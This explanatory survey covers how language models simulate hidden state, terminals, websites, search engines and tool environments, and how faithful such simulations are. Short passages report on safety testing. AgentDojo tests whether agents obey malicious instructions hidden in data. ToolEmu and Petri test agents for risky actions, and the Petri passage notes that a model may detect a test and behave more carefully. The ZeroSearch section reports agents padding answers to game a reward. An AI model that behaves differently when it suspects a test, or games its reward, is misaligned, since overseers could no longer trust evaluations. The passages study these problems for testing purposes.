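*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later measured this. The user asks a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and a prewritten reply confirms that it has. The user then asks whether the number is 1 or, in other copies of the conversation, whether it is 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. An honest player with a number in mind would say yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the ten shares of yes answers should add up to 1.

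For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 never answered yes. Any particular number is probably wrong, so "No" is the more likely answer to each question on its own. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the right one, but the number 7 accounted for more than half of it. Its total rose to 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 with a range of 1 to 20.

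A total of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had a number in mind, though. A perfect predictor without one could also total 1, by saying yes to each question a tenth of the time. The low totals therefore show that most of these models were also bad at imitating someone who has picked a number.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten listed numbers and then answer questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns and DeepSeek-V3.1's in 38%, even at temperature zero. Luo and colleagues interpret this as the model's internal goal drifting.

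Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the models may never have made a choice that could drift. He told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, and so the same internal state, yet the models' later answers were spread over all ten options. When he instead wrote into the prompt that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift almost disappeared. These models can keep to a choice they are given, but telling them to choose secretly did not make them choose.

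The same problem makes a language model a poor host for hangman, in which a player guesses a secret word letter by letter. Suppose the player has reached `_ a _ e`, both "cake" and "game" are still possible, and the next guess is K. The host should fill in a K if the word is "cake" and say there isn't one if it is "game". But the transcript is the same in both cases, so the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible replies, and these can't be right for both words.

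*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a proof that a model relying only on the visible conversation can't both leave the word open and answer according to a fixed word. That claim is slightly too strong under the paper's definitions. A model that picks "cake" in every game would satisfy both conditions, because a player who didn't know it always did so couldn't tell whether the word was "cake" or "game". The argument does rule out a word that varies between games with identical transcripts.

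To test this, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and made several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, drawn from five that fitted the game so far, including the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models passed in 2 to 12% of games when the software discarded their reasoning after each turn, as chat interfaces usually do, and in 82 to 98% when it kept the reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues also document the failure in the ordinary chat interfaces for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

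A player in a single game might never notice that the model didn't choose a word at the start, because the game looks the same as long as some word fits all its answers. The player can see the difference only by copying the conversation or regenerating a reply.

### Could something else hold the answer?

A model's activations are computed from its weights and the transcript, so two runs with the same text have the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. This means the activations can't store an unwritten number that is 3 in one run and 8 in the other.

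This leaves two ways for an answer to exist before the model states it. The model might compute the same favourite number every time, or its choice might depend on how it worded an earlier reply. For example, "Got it!" might make 3 likely, while "Okay, I'm ready" might make 8 likely. Both Huang and colleagues and Shkolnikov ruled out the second possibility by making the model's first reply identical in every run.

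To look for such a choice, a researcher could have the model write its own first reply in many runs, copy each run several times, and ask each copy for the number in a different way. If the answers agree within each run but differ between runs, something in each run's text has fixed the number. If they agree across all runs, the model defaults to the same number regardless of how it worded the first reply.

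A researcher could also train a probe to predict the answer from the activations before the model states it, but the probe might succeed for the wrong reason. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that activations also record how far the model has got through a reply with a fixed layout. It therefore compares two summaries of the activations, one trained to capture the coming answer and the other to capture the position in the reply, and finds that each predicts its own target better than the other does. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which reports preliminary evidence from Qwen3-8B, took readings at five positions before the answer, where they couldn't simply repeat its words, and at a sixth on the answer itself to check that the method worked. Both papers concern answers to a question in the prompt, which a model may be able to work out early, whereas a free choice among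 ten numbers gives it nothing to work out. The strongest test would be to change the activations and see whether the stated number changes to match, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

Hidden reasoning is a simpler way to settle an answer. If a reasoning model writes "I'll pick 4" where the user can't see it, the number is in the transcript and stays settled for as long as the software keeps that text, though another run can produce a different number. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested this approach in a footnote, along with writing the object into the visible conversation in coded form.

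A correct answer after hidden reasoning doesn't show that the model chose early, though. Huang and colleagues also asked models to think of four numbers and follow a mind-reading trick, in which the numbers are copied, moved and removed until one is left. The last number always matches one the player set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 gave two matching numbers in 2.7% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in all 150 trials, but it could have invented the four numbers only when the final question arrived and then worked through the whole trick.

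### PyTorch 1.12.1

In Degrave's session, the transcript had left open which version of PyTorch, a machine learning library, was current. When he had the simulated machine look it up, ChatGPT printed 1.12.1. This is puzzling because the real version 1.12.1 came out on 5 August 2022, and ChatGPT's training data was supposed to end in September 2021. Degrave playfully concluded that the machine was in an alternative universe.

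One explanation is that the model extrapolated. PyTorch had reached version 1.9 by the cutoff, and a new version came out every few months, so a model predicting what a terminal would show at a later date could continue the series to 1.10, 1.11 or 1.12. Version numbers are regular enough that such a guess has a good chance of matching a real release. The version it gave was slightly out of date, because PyTorch had reached 1.13 by the December session.

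The other explanation is that some of the training text was newer than the stated cutoff. OpenAI said the model underlying ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, which is before August. But the human trainers wrote their conversations later and may have mentioned newer software.

A made-up example shows how little a single reply can settle. Suppose a model that is extrapolating prints 1.12.1 in 3% of runs, and one that has seen newer text prints it in 60%. The reply is 20 times as likely if the model has seen newer text. This would raise the probability that it has from 10% to 69%, or from 1% to only 17%, depending on the initial estimate.

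Sampling the reply many times would have been more informative. The answers should scatter over neighbouring numbers if the model was extrapolating, including some that PyTorch never released, such as 1.10.3, but cluster on 1.12.1 if it had seen newer text. Asking about facts that follow no pattern, such as what changed in version 1.12, would also have helped. Degrave published only one reply, so the question remains open.

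Models can also err in the other direction. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot that names France, the 2018 winner, as the current World Cup champion because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. It answers as a well-informed person would have in 2018. The transcript may also leave open the date of a simulated scene, and the right version number depends on that date. If the `date` command had already printed a day in 2021, ChatGPT should have been less likely to print 1.12.1.

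### Dice and coins

Some facts are not settled even on a real machine until a command produces them, such as the result of a program's die roll. To simulate the roll, a model only needs to give each face a probability of one in six. The sampling loop then picks a face, so the simulated die is fair at the usual temperature of 1. At temperature zero, the same prompt gives the same face every time.

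In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. They requested 1,000 samples per distribution, each in a separate conversation, and checked whether the results were statistically compatible with the target. Ten models failed on all 15 distributions, and the other passed on one.

With 1,000 samples, the test is strict enough that a coin meant to land on 1 in 70% of tosses would fail if it did so in about 74%. But most models missed the 70% target by about 30 percentage points, as they would by always answering 1, so the test's strictness doesn't explain why they failed.

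When the models wrote all 1,000 samples in a single reply, they did somewhat better, and the best model passed the test on 40% of the distributions. Each number could then depend on the earlier ones, so a model that had written too many 1s could follow them with more 0s. This improves the overall proportions, but real coin tosses are independent of each other.

The same weakness affects simulated program interpreters. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) included short Python programs with random output among its 448 problems. It collected 100 separate answers to each problem and used a more lenient test. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%, both below the 17.7% of Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model. Programs that produced their distribution indirectly, for example by dividing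 one random number by the sum of two, were among the hardest.

Being better at finding the most likely answer doesn't help here and may even hurt. Abaskohi and colleagues cite work by West and Potts in which base models generated random numbers better than models with further training. That training rewards good individual replies, but a single reply of "4" doesn't show whether the next hundred will also be 4.

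Models can often recognize the right distribution without being able to produce it. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging whether a set of coin tosses matched a stated probability, but its own tosses were biased towards 1. The share of 1s was off by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language but almost all landed on the same side in another.

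Reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reproduces a model's written reasoning for picking a random number from 1 to 100. The model lists 45 as the speed of a record, 73 as a page number and 7 as a lucky number, then picks 43. This reasoning adds no randomness beyond what the sampling loop supplies.

Xiao and colleagues got better results by supplying some of the randomness from outside. A program tosses a fair coin, and the model only decides whether to accept the result. If the model rejects it, the program tosses again. To get a 1 in 70% of accepted tosses, the model should accept every 1 and three-sevenths of the 0s. For Llama, this reduced the average error over four wordings from about 20 percentage points to 6. Some bias remains because the model still has to accept the right share of 0s.

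The Qwen Team's benchmark accepts any process number in the right range, which is reasonable for a single command. But checking outputs one at a time won't reveal a biased die, because a die that always lands on 4 would pass every check.

### When invention is an error

Whether an invented detail is a mistake depends on what it is supposed to match. In Degrave's session, the model could invent any plausible file because there was no real machine. A text adventure is better when the model can invent a letter as the player opens a drawer. In these cases, the model only has to stay consistent with what it has already written.

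If the user is asking about `notes.txt` on a real server, the same to-do list is an error, because the file's contents are already fixed even though the transcript doesn't show them. The prompt and reply can be identical for a real server and an imaginary one, so the text may not show whether the invention is acceptable or an error. PyTorch 1.12.1 was a reasonable version for an imaginary machine, but a developer who took it to be the latest real release would have been one version behind.

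A simulation can also do harm when there is no real system behind it. Baldelli and colleagues had models play a patient with a hidden illness while a simple program, standing in for a medical student practising diagnosis, asked about symptoms. Such an exercise assumes that the symptoms come from one illness. When their reasoning was discarded after each turn, the models confirmed the illness they had revealed, and no other, in only 2 to 26% of conversations. A student could reach a diagnosis that fitted every answer and be told it was wrong, because the model had just settled on another.

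## Invented search engines, websites and tools

Degrave's simulated machine had no network connection, but ChatGPT could still print what a web request might return. After looking up the PyTorch version, Degrave opened Lynx, a browser that shows pages as plain text, and went to ChatGPT's web address. ChatGPT printed a page for sending messages to a large language model called Assistant. Degrave sent it a question about artificial intelligence in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, and Assistant answered correctly. Willison describes such replies as hallucinated responses from imagined versions of ChatGPT's interface. Finally, Degrave had Assistant simulate another Linux machine.

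ChatGPT wrote the page, the chatbot and the second machine in a single transcript, without sending any of these requests to the web. The inner chatbot could explain artificial intelligence because the same network was predicting its words. Another level of nesting takes only a little more text, but the model has to keep track of which level each command is meant for. If the inner and outer machines each have a file called `jokes.txt`, the right reply to `cat jokes.txt` depends on which machine the user is typing into.

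### What a search engine has to supply

A search engine's reply comes almost entirely from outside the conversation, whereas a terminal's reply often follows from earlier commands. *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a query about *Big Eyes*, a 2014 Tim Burton film. A real search engine would return a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a short excerpt called a snippet. To imitate it, a model has to choose sites that would plausibly cover the film, put them in a believable order and write snippets in the usual clipped style. If the user opens a result, the model also has to produce the text of the page. The facts in both the results and the pages should be true.

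Most of these requirements concern form, which models learn well. The Qwen Team tracked its model's simulated search results for the *Big Eyes* query during reinforcement learning. After 100 steps, the model gave a plausible but made-up address on the film database IMDb. After 200 steps, it had changed the film's number in that address and listed its sources in a natural order, with Wikipedia first, then IMDb, the *New York Times* and Rotten Tomatoes. But a well-formed address may not lead to the right film, and a well-formed reference may not lead to a paper. Across all the environments the model simulated, factual accuracy improved the most of the qualities the team scored, but its score remained the lowest throughout training.

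The Qwen Team classifies search as a stateless environment because a query does not change the web. The model therefore doesn't have to track deletions that produce no output, but its results must still agree with each other. If a snippet dates a film to 2014, the full page should too.

A model's training data may cover a famous film well enough to do this, but it can't include yesterday's news. That isn't a problem for websites made for entertainment, since nobody expects their pages to be true, but developers who train AI agents to search have to deal with it. Some have given the simulator the right answer, and others have replaced the real world with an invented one.

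### Websites made on request

In March 2024, Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research introduced WorldSim, a prompt that turned Anthropic's Claude 3 into a terminal for imaginary universes. Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024) includes his demonstration. The prompt tells Claude that the assistant is in the mood for a command line and that the user is interacting directly with the simulator. In janus's terms, though, the terminal is another simulacrum that replaces the assistant.

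Malhotra moved between folders with ordinary commands. When he asked for one called `companies`, Claude filled it with Apple, Google, Anthropic and others, then opened the Anthropic folder unprompted. Malhotra soon came across a program with the Windows extension `.exe`. He had been told it was the wrong kind of file for a Linux terminal, but he ran it anyway, and it printed a welcome message and a list of commands for creating universes. A real Linux terminal would normally have printed an error, but Claude went along with what the user seemed to want.

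These commands existed only in the transcript. Malhotra expected that anyone who started over would get quite different commands, so he shared his version for others to continue from. Claude also had to resolve an ambiguity when he asked for a universe and for Twitter without specifying which came first. It created both at once, and the first tweet appeared 4.5 billion years later.

WorldSim inspired Rob Haisfield and Sean Lee to build WebSim, which does the same for websites. *20 Minutes into the Future with Websim*, a user's account from its first month, describes a browser window inside the user's real browser. The user types an invented address or a plain description, and Claude writes a page to match. Claude writes each linked page only when somebody clicks the link, and it makes up a response when the user submits a form. Haisfield explained that no address produces a "page not found"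 error. Every part of an address works as a prompt, so adding `year=2035` moves the page into the future. He also visited the Wikipedia of a universe where octopuses, not humans, were the intelligent species.

Unlike Degrave's pages, some of WebSim's really work, because Claude writes each page as code that the user's browser runs. The first WebSim copy of Figma, a design tool, looked like the original but did nothing. A user asked for working drawing tools, and after a few rounds the page could draw rectangles and save the picture as a real file. The browser does the drawing once Claude has written the tool, so the rectangles no longer depend on the model's predictions.

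The data on a page can also be real or invented. WebSim's *Advanced Guide* gives an example of each. One user's site about Mars sends queries to `/api/martianplants`, and the model returns plants from a database that does not exist. Another site fetches the current weather from a public service and shows it on a map. A visitor who clicks on either gets a tidy record, and its format doesn't show whether the model made it up.

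According to WebSim's *Intermediate Guide*, the pages a user has already visited influence the next one. The guide therefore recommends starting small. For example, a user who wants a sound mixer with plug-ins should first generate pages about the plug-ins, so that the model has a description of how they work when it writes the mixer. The same address produces a new page when typed into another account, so users who want to show somebody a particular page have to share a link to the saved copy. Later versions of WebSim also keep a full history of each project, as WebSim's *The Guide* explains.

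The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Latent Space interviewed about both systems, observed that they generate much of their state on the spot. After a dramatic change, the system makes up something new and presents it as the result of a transition that never took place. For example, a user who clicks "delete account" may see a confirmation page even though no account existed, and whether later pages treat the account as deleted depends on what the model writes next.

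Developers still build browsers like this. *LLM Navigator* (2026) describes one that gives the model the previous page when the user clicks a link, so that the new page can follow from it. In July 2026, Vidy Thatte of Google DeepMind released Gem, an experimental browser that uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. *Un navigateur basé sur Gemini génère chaque site Web* reports that Gem treats every address as a prompt and writes its own version of a site even if the real one exists. *This AI Browser Is Building the Front End for the Dead Internet* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a later update that instead puts a generated design on top of the real site.

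### A desktop the model could not see

In 2025, Anthropic previewed "Imagine with Claude" for five days. It was a whole desktop, with windows and icons, that ran in a browser. According to its launch text on Product Hunt, no functionality was predetermined and no code was prewritten. When the user typed a request or clicked on something, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded with commands that opened windows or replaced parts of the page.

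In *AI desktop in Anthropic's browser*, Wintermeyer tested how well the desktop's parts worked together by opening a terminal whose files Claude had invented. When he created or deleted a file there, the change also appeared in the file manager. For a database of lottery numbers, Claude searched the real internet and put the results into a new application. A digital clock worked after one prompt, while an analogue clock needed three more.

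He also asked Claude to remove the yellow notes from the desktop. Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had no information about what was on the screen. It guessed that the page's code would label the notes with common names such as `note` or `sticky-note` and sent three commands to remove anything with those labels. The notes disappeared, though the same request sometimes failed on a fresh desktop. The notes were part of the page in the user's browser but weren't in the transcript, whereas the files in a simulated terminal exist only in the transcript.

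The user had to start the desktop again once the session reached 100,000 tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic added the capability to ordinary Claude conversations as interactive visuals, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets interactive visuals to enhance learning* (2026).

### Training search agents without a search engine

Training an agent to search the web takes tens of thousands of searches, and search companies charge for them. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a language model in place of Google during training, then tested the agents on the real Google.

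The researchers first collected examples by having a language model answer questions with a real search engine. A model then labeled each retrieved document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write both kinds of document. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is the Google search engine and ask for five documents of about 30 words each, using the word "useful" or "noisy" to control which kind it writes.

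The prompt also contains the question the agent is trying to answer and the correct answer. This largely solves the problem of missing facts, but a real search engine receives only the query.

The agent, a separate language model, then practises on questions from two public datasets. It writes down its reasoning, sends a query, reads the five documents and either searches again or answers. Its reward depends on how many words its answer shares with the correct one:

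reward = 2 × shared words / (words in the agent's answer + words in the correct answer)

Agents trained with a stricter reward for matching the correct answer had learned to write long answers that were more likely to contain it. The formula used instead lowers the reward for every extra word. The researchers update the agent only on the tokens it wrote itself, because also training it on the simulator's documents made training unstable.

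The share of noisy results rises as training goes on. At step i of m, the probability of a noisy result is

pᵢ = pₛ + (pₑ − pₛ) · (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

where pₛ and pₑ are the probabilities at the start and the end. For agents with 7 billion parameters, these were 0 and 0.75. Halfway through, the fraction is (2 − 1)/3, so only a quarter of the results are noisy, and most of the increase comes in the second half. The idea is that the agent learns how to use the search tool before it has to deal with bad results.

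The table shows how well versions of one agent, Qwen2.5-3B, did on seven sets of questions after training with different search engines. All of them used the real Google in the test.

| Search engine during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 8.8 |
| 3B simulator, prompted only | 29.4 |
| 14B simulator, prompted only | 31.5 |
| 3B simulator, fine-tuned | 30.5 |
| 7B simulator, fine-tuned | 33.5 |
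| 14B simulator, fine-tuned | 34.5 |
| Google | 32.8 |

All six agents trained with the fine-tuned 14B simulator did better on average than the same models trained with Google, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, though the Google-trained agents sometimes did better on individual sets of questions. The safest conclusion is that the simulator was about as good for training as Google. It was also much cheaper, since about 64,000 searches would have cost $587 with Google, compared with $71 for the computers that ran the largest simulator.

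The 14-billion-parameter simulator had the answer in its prompt, so these results don't show that it knows as much as Google. Its documents contain errors in facts that the prompt did not supply. Asked who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, it correctly put Tom Dumoulin second, but listed Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third. Another useful document correctly named *The Angel of Darkness* as the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, but dated the sequel to 1994 instead of 1997, and a third document dated it to 2018. These errors don't affect the agent's reward as long as it picks out the right name.

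Sun and colleagues credit part of the success to the gradual increase in noise. When they made half of the results noisy throughout, the 3B agent's average score fell from 34.5% to 32.6%. However, the gradual schedule for this agent never went above 25% noise, so the agent may have done better because it saw fewer noisy results overall.

### Searching a world that does not exist

Another drawback of training a search agent on ordinary questions is that the agent may already be able to answer them. If it can name Dumoulin as the runner-up from memory, it can earn the reward without learning how to search. A 7-billion-parameter agent that Sun and colleagues trained to reason without a search tool still answered 27% of the test questions correctly, compared with 41% for the best agent of that size with search.

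The Qwen Team avoided this by making up the facts. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. The team designed each database to hold the kind of facts found in real documents, then had a language model fill it with invented entries. A database query produced an answer, and a model then wrote a question to match. One world contains a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with real brands but made-up phones. Automatic checks ensured that the facts were plausible and couldn't be found on the real web.

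Qwen-AgentWorld, the team's language world model, then simulated the search engine by writing search results and web pages that agreed with the world's premises. In a world where 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, for example, it can produce matching population records and news articles.

An agent can't remember the sales of a phone that nobody has made, so it has to search and read to find the answer. The team sees a second advantage in using fictional worlds. If a simulator imitates the real web, the agent may come to believe the simulator's mistakes, such as the wrong date for Carr's novel. Facts about an obviously fictional world are harder to confuse with real ones, although a ranking of real phone brands in 2029 seems easier to mistake for fact than details of a colony on Mars.

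The team tested the agents on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the agent fills in a table with information from the real web. The main score combines how many of the agent's entries are correct with how many of the required entries it found. Training in the fictional worlds raised the score of a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after training with a live search engine. Training in the fictional worlds also raised the score of a model with 397 billion parameters from 70.1 to 74.0.

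The lead over live search can't be attributed entirely to the invented facts, because the team also told the simulator to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering". The agent had to open the pages to get a complete answer. The questions must have differed too, since a live search engine can't answer questions about an invented world.

The agents' behaviour suggests that the snippets mattered. Both agents learned to search less, from about five queries per task to about three and a half. But the agent in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent with live search went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. Opening more pages probably helps on WideSearch, where a missing entry lowers the score.

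Another of the team's experiments suggests the same thing. The team trained agents to use simulated software tools, with and without instructions telling the simulator to return errors, withhold intermediate results and stay consistent with the state the task required. On MCPMark, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the agent scored 21.5% before training, 24.6% after training without the instructions and 33.8% after training with them. On a second benchmark, Tool Decathlon, training without the instructions slightly lowered the score. The team did not make this comparison for search, where it used the instructions from the start. Training one agent in fictional worlds with long snippets, and another on live search with shortened ones, would separate the two effects.

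The simulator must also be able to withhold an answer. Unlike Google, which doesn't have the user's next question in advance, the simulator has the answer in its prompt and must write results as though it didn't. In its written reasoning, Qwen-AgentWorld checks whether a query is related to the answer and, if not, makes sure that no snippet reveals it.

### Simulated tools for safety tests

Researchers can't safely use a real bank account to test whether an agent would empty the wrong one, and building a realistic imitation bank takes a lot of programming. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a system in which GPT-4 simulates tools such as banks, mailboxes and door locks, so that nobody has to build them. GPT-4 receives a description of each tool and everything the agent has done so far, then writes what the tool would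 return.

In an adversarial version, GPT-4 also looks for situations where the agent is likely to do harm. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill without saying which account to use, the simulator might invent two accounts, one of them holding the rent money, to test whether the agent asks before paying. Inventing details is useful here because the simulator can create the risks needed to test the agent. Another model then reads the session and judges whether the agent's actions were risky.

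The benchmark had 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers found that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures with real tools, and that more than 80% of the simulated sessions were free of critical mistakes by the simulator. The researchers also took seven severe failures by a ChatGPT agent in a simulated terminal and reproduced six of them in a real one.

Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic judge. If 68.8% of those failures were real, the true rate would be about 16%, plus any failures the judge missed. This level of accuracy is good enough to find problems for a person to check, but not to certify that an agent is safe. The agents and the simulator are also models from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

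Researchers have since replaced ToolEmu in two ways. One is to write the tools as ordinary programs, as Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) did in *AgentDojo*, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Its mailbox and bank account are simple programs with stored data, so a test can check what the agent changed. This avoids the errors in stored data that Liu and colleagues found in EnvSimBench, but somebody has to program every new tool.

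The other way keeps the simulation and uses a stronger model. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditing model plays both the user and the tools. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different reply, which a real mail server wouldn't allow. The simulation has to convince the model under test as well as the researcher. If a tool returns something implausible, the model may detect the test and behave more carefully than it would with a real bank account.

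## How faithful simulated terminals and environments are

Developers who train agents on a simulated search engine, or test them with a simulated bank account, need to know how closely the simulation's behavior matches the real system's. Researchers measure this in several ways, and a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Comparing the text

The simplest test is to run an action in the real system and check whether the simulator's output is identical. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World* for five text environments, including ALFWorld (a household game), TextWorld (a generator of small text adventures) and WebShop (an imitation online shop). Each model received the real history of a session and the next action, and had to predict the environment's response word for word.

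With three examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 77% of responses in ALFWorld, 49% in TextWorld and 57% in WebShop. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, matched 99.9%, 71% and 79% after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of recorded sessions from each environment.

Some of this difference comes only from wording. GPT-5 matched 9% of TextWorld responses with no examples and 44% with three. Three examples can't teach a model much about rooms and keys, but they show how the game phrases its replies. Exact-match scoring also penalizes models for missing details they can't predict, as it did in EnvSimBench.

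Similarity scores give partial credit instead, but they can be too lenient. In *LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025), 13 mostly small models predicted the output of 138 Linux commands. A reply counted as successful if either of two similarity scores was above 0.4. One of these, Jaro-Winkler similarity, measures how many characters two strings share in roughly the same order. All 13 models averaged more than 0.4 on it, even a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters whose replies shared almost no phrases with the real output.

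Such a score can be high even when the simulator gets the answer wrong. Suppose a user counts the words in a file, and a real machine prints `52 notes.txt` where the simulator prints `37 notes.txt`. Ten of the twelve characters match, so the Jaro-Winkler similarity is 0.89, but the word count, which is all the user asked for, is wrong.

Much of a command's output is the same on every machine. The system in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (2026) selects a template containing this fixed text, and a small model then fills in the details of the particular machine, such as file names and values. This improved the average score for complete replies with all five models tested, but the paper also scores the filled gaps separately, because a complete reply can score well just by reproducing the fixed text.

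### Whether an agent would do the same thing

A small error can also matter more than a large one. Suppose an agent is looking for a blue shirt, and the shop returns a page of ten products, including one. If a simulator leaves out six of the other products, the agent can still buy the shirt, but if it leaves out only the shirt, the task becomes impossible.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, removed either the irrelevant content or the target from real observations and scored the results. A measure of word overlap wrongly scored observations higher without the target (0.96) than without the irrelevant content (0.80). GPT-4o, used as a judge, made the same mistake, with scores of 0.82 and 0.47. Exact match gave zero to both.

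The researchers' own measure uses a second language model, Qwen3-8B, as a reference agent. They take the action that came next in the recorded session, such as a click on the shirt, and compute how probable the reference agent finds it after the real page and after the predicted one. If ℓ is the average log probability of the action's tokens, the score is

R = −|ℓ_predicted − ℓ_real|

The best possible score is zero. Because of the absolute value, the score falls whether the predicted page hides the action or makes it too obvious. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.76 when the irrelevant content was missing and 0.10 when the target was missing.

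This measure covers only one recorded action and one reference agent. A predicted page could leave the reference agent just as likely to take that action and still mislead an agent that would have tried a different one.

### Replaying the actions

A more direct test is whether actions that work in the simulation also work in the real environment. Li and colleagues had agents attempt each task once in the real environment and once in the simulated one, then replayed the actions from the simulation in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment directly.

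With the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop across seven agents. The same model had done worse in TextWorld than in WebShop on the exact-match test. Many of its TextWorld errors must therefore have been harmless differences in wording, while its WebShop errors more often misled agents.

However, an average can hide a lot of disagreement about individual tasks. Huang and colleagues ran 200 WebShop tasks with Qwen3-8B as the agent and the same kind of fine-tuned simulator. The agent solved 29 tasks in the real shop, and the actions it took in the simulation solved 24 when replayed in the real shop, a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 of those 24 were among the 29 the agent had solved directly. They therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in the real environment that the replayed actions also solve,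 which is 0.34 here.

They then trained the simulator further, using the score from the reference agent as the reward. The pairwise ratio rose to 0.48 for this agent and from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.73 to 0.74 for GPT-5. They trained each version only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Replay also exposes simulators that are too easy. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small agent, solved 85 of 200 tasks in a simulated TextWorld and none in the real one. After the simulator was retrained, false successes fell to 19. Strong agents solved nearly everything in both versions, so an evaluation in the first simulator would have greatly understated the gap between them and the weak agent.

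Replay also has weaknesses. The actions are fixed, so the agent can't adjust when the real system responds differently, and a trivial early difference can ruin the whole run. A successful replay doesn't test parts of the environment that the agent never used. Replay also requires access to the real system, and people often build simulators because they lack that access.

### Grading predictions with another model

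AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen Team released in June 2026 with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, compares single predictions with recordings of real systems. To make the recordings, the team ran AI agents, most often Claude Opus 4.6, on established tasks in seven domains: software tools, search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Each of the 2,170 samples contains a real history, an action and the observation that followed.

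GPT-5.2 compares the predicted observation with the real one and grades the prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and quality (completeness without padding). It applies the separate standards for deterministic content, pre-existing content and runtime metadata described in the first section. The final score is the average of the five grades, rescaled to 0 to 100, so it isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

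| Model | Terminal | Search | All seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.7 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 29.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 35.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 54.0 | 36.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without simulator training | 55.3 | 30.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, without simulator training | 46.1 | 26.0 | 47.7 |

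The specialised Qwen model scored highest, but its lead over GPT-5.4 was under half a point, too small to call it the better simulator. Search was the hardest domain for every model.

Grades from a language model could reflect that model's biases, so the team repeated the scoring with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three judges differed in strictness but ranked the simulators almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. All three gave their lowest grades for factual accuracy.

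Newer models show the same pattern. Long and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the terminal samples in autumn 2026. It scored 66 for format, 65 for consistency and 42 for factual accuracy, and its average across the five grades was 56. On websites, it scored 93 for format and 38 for factual accuracy. A well-formed page can therefore get a respectable average even when much of its content is false.

### Training a model to be an environment

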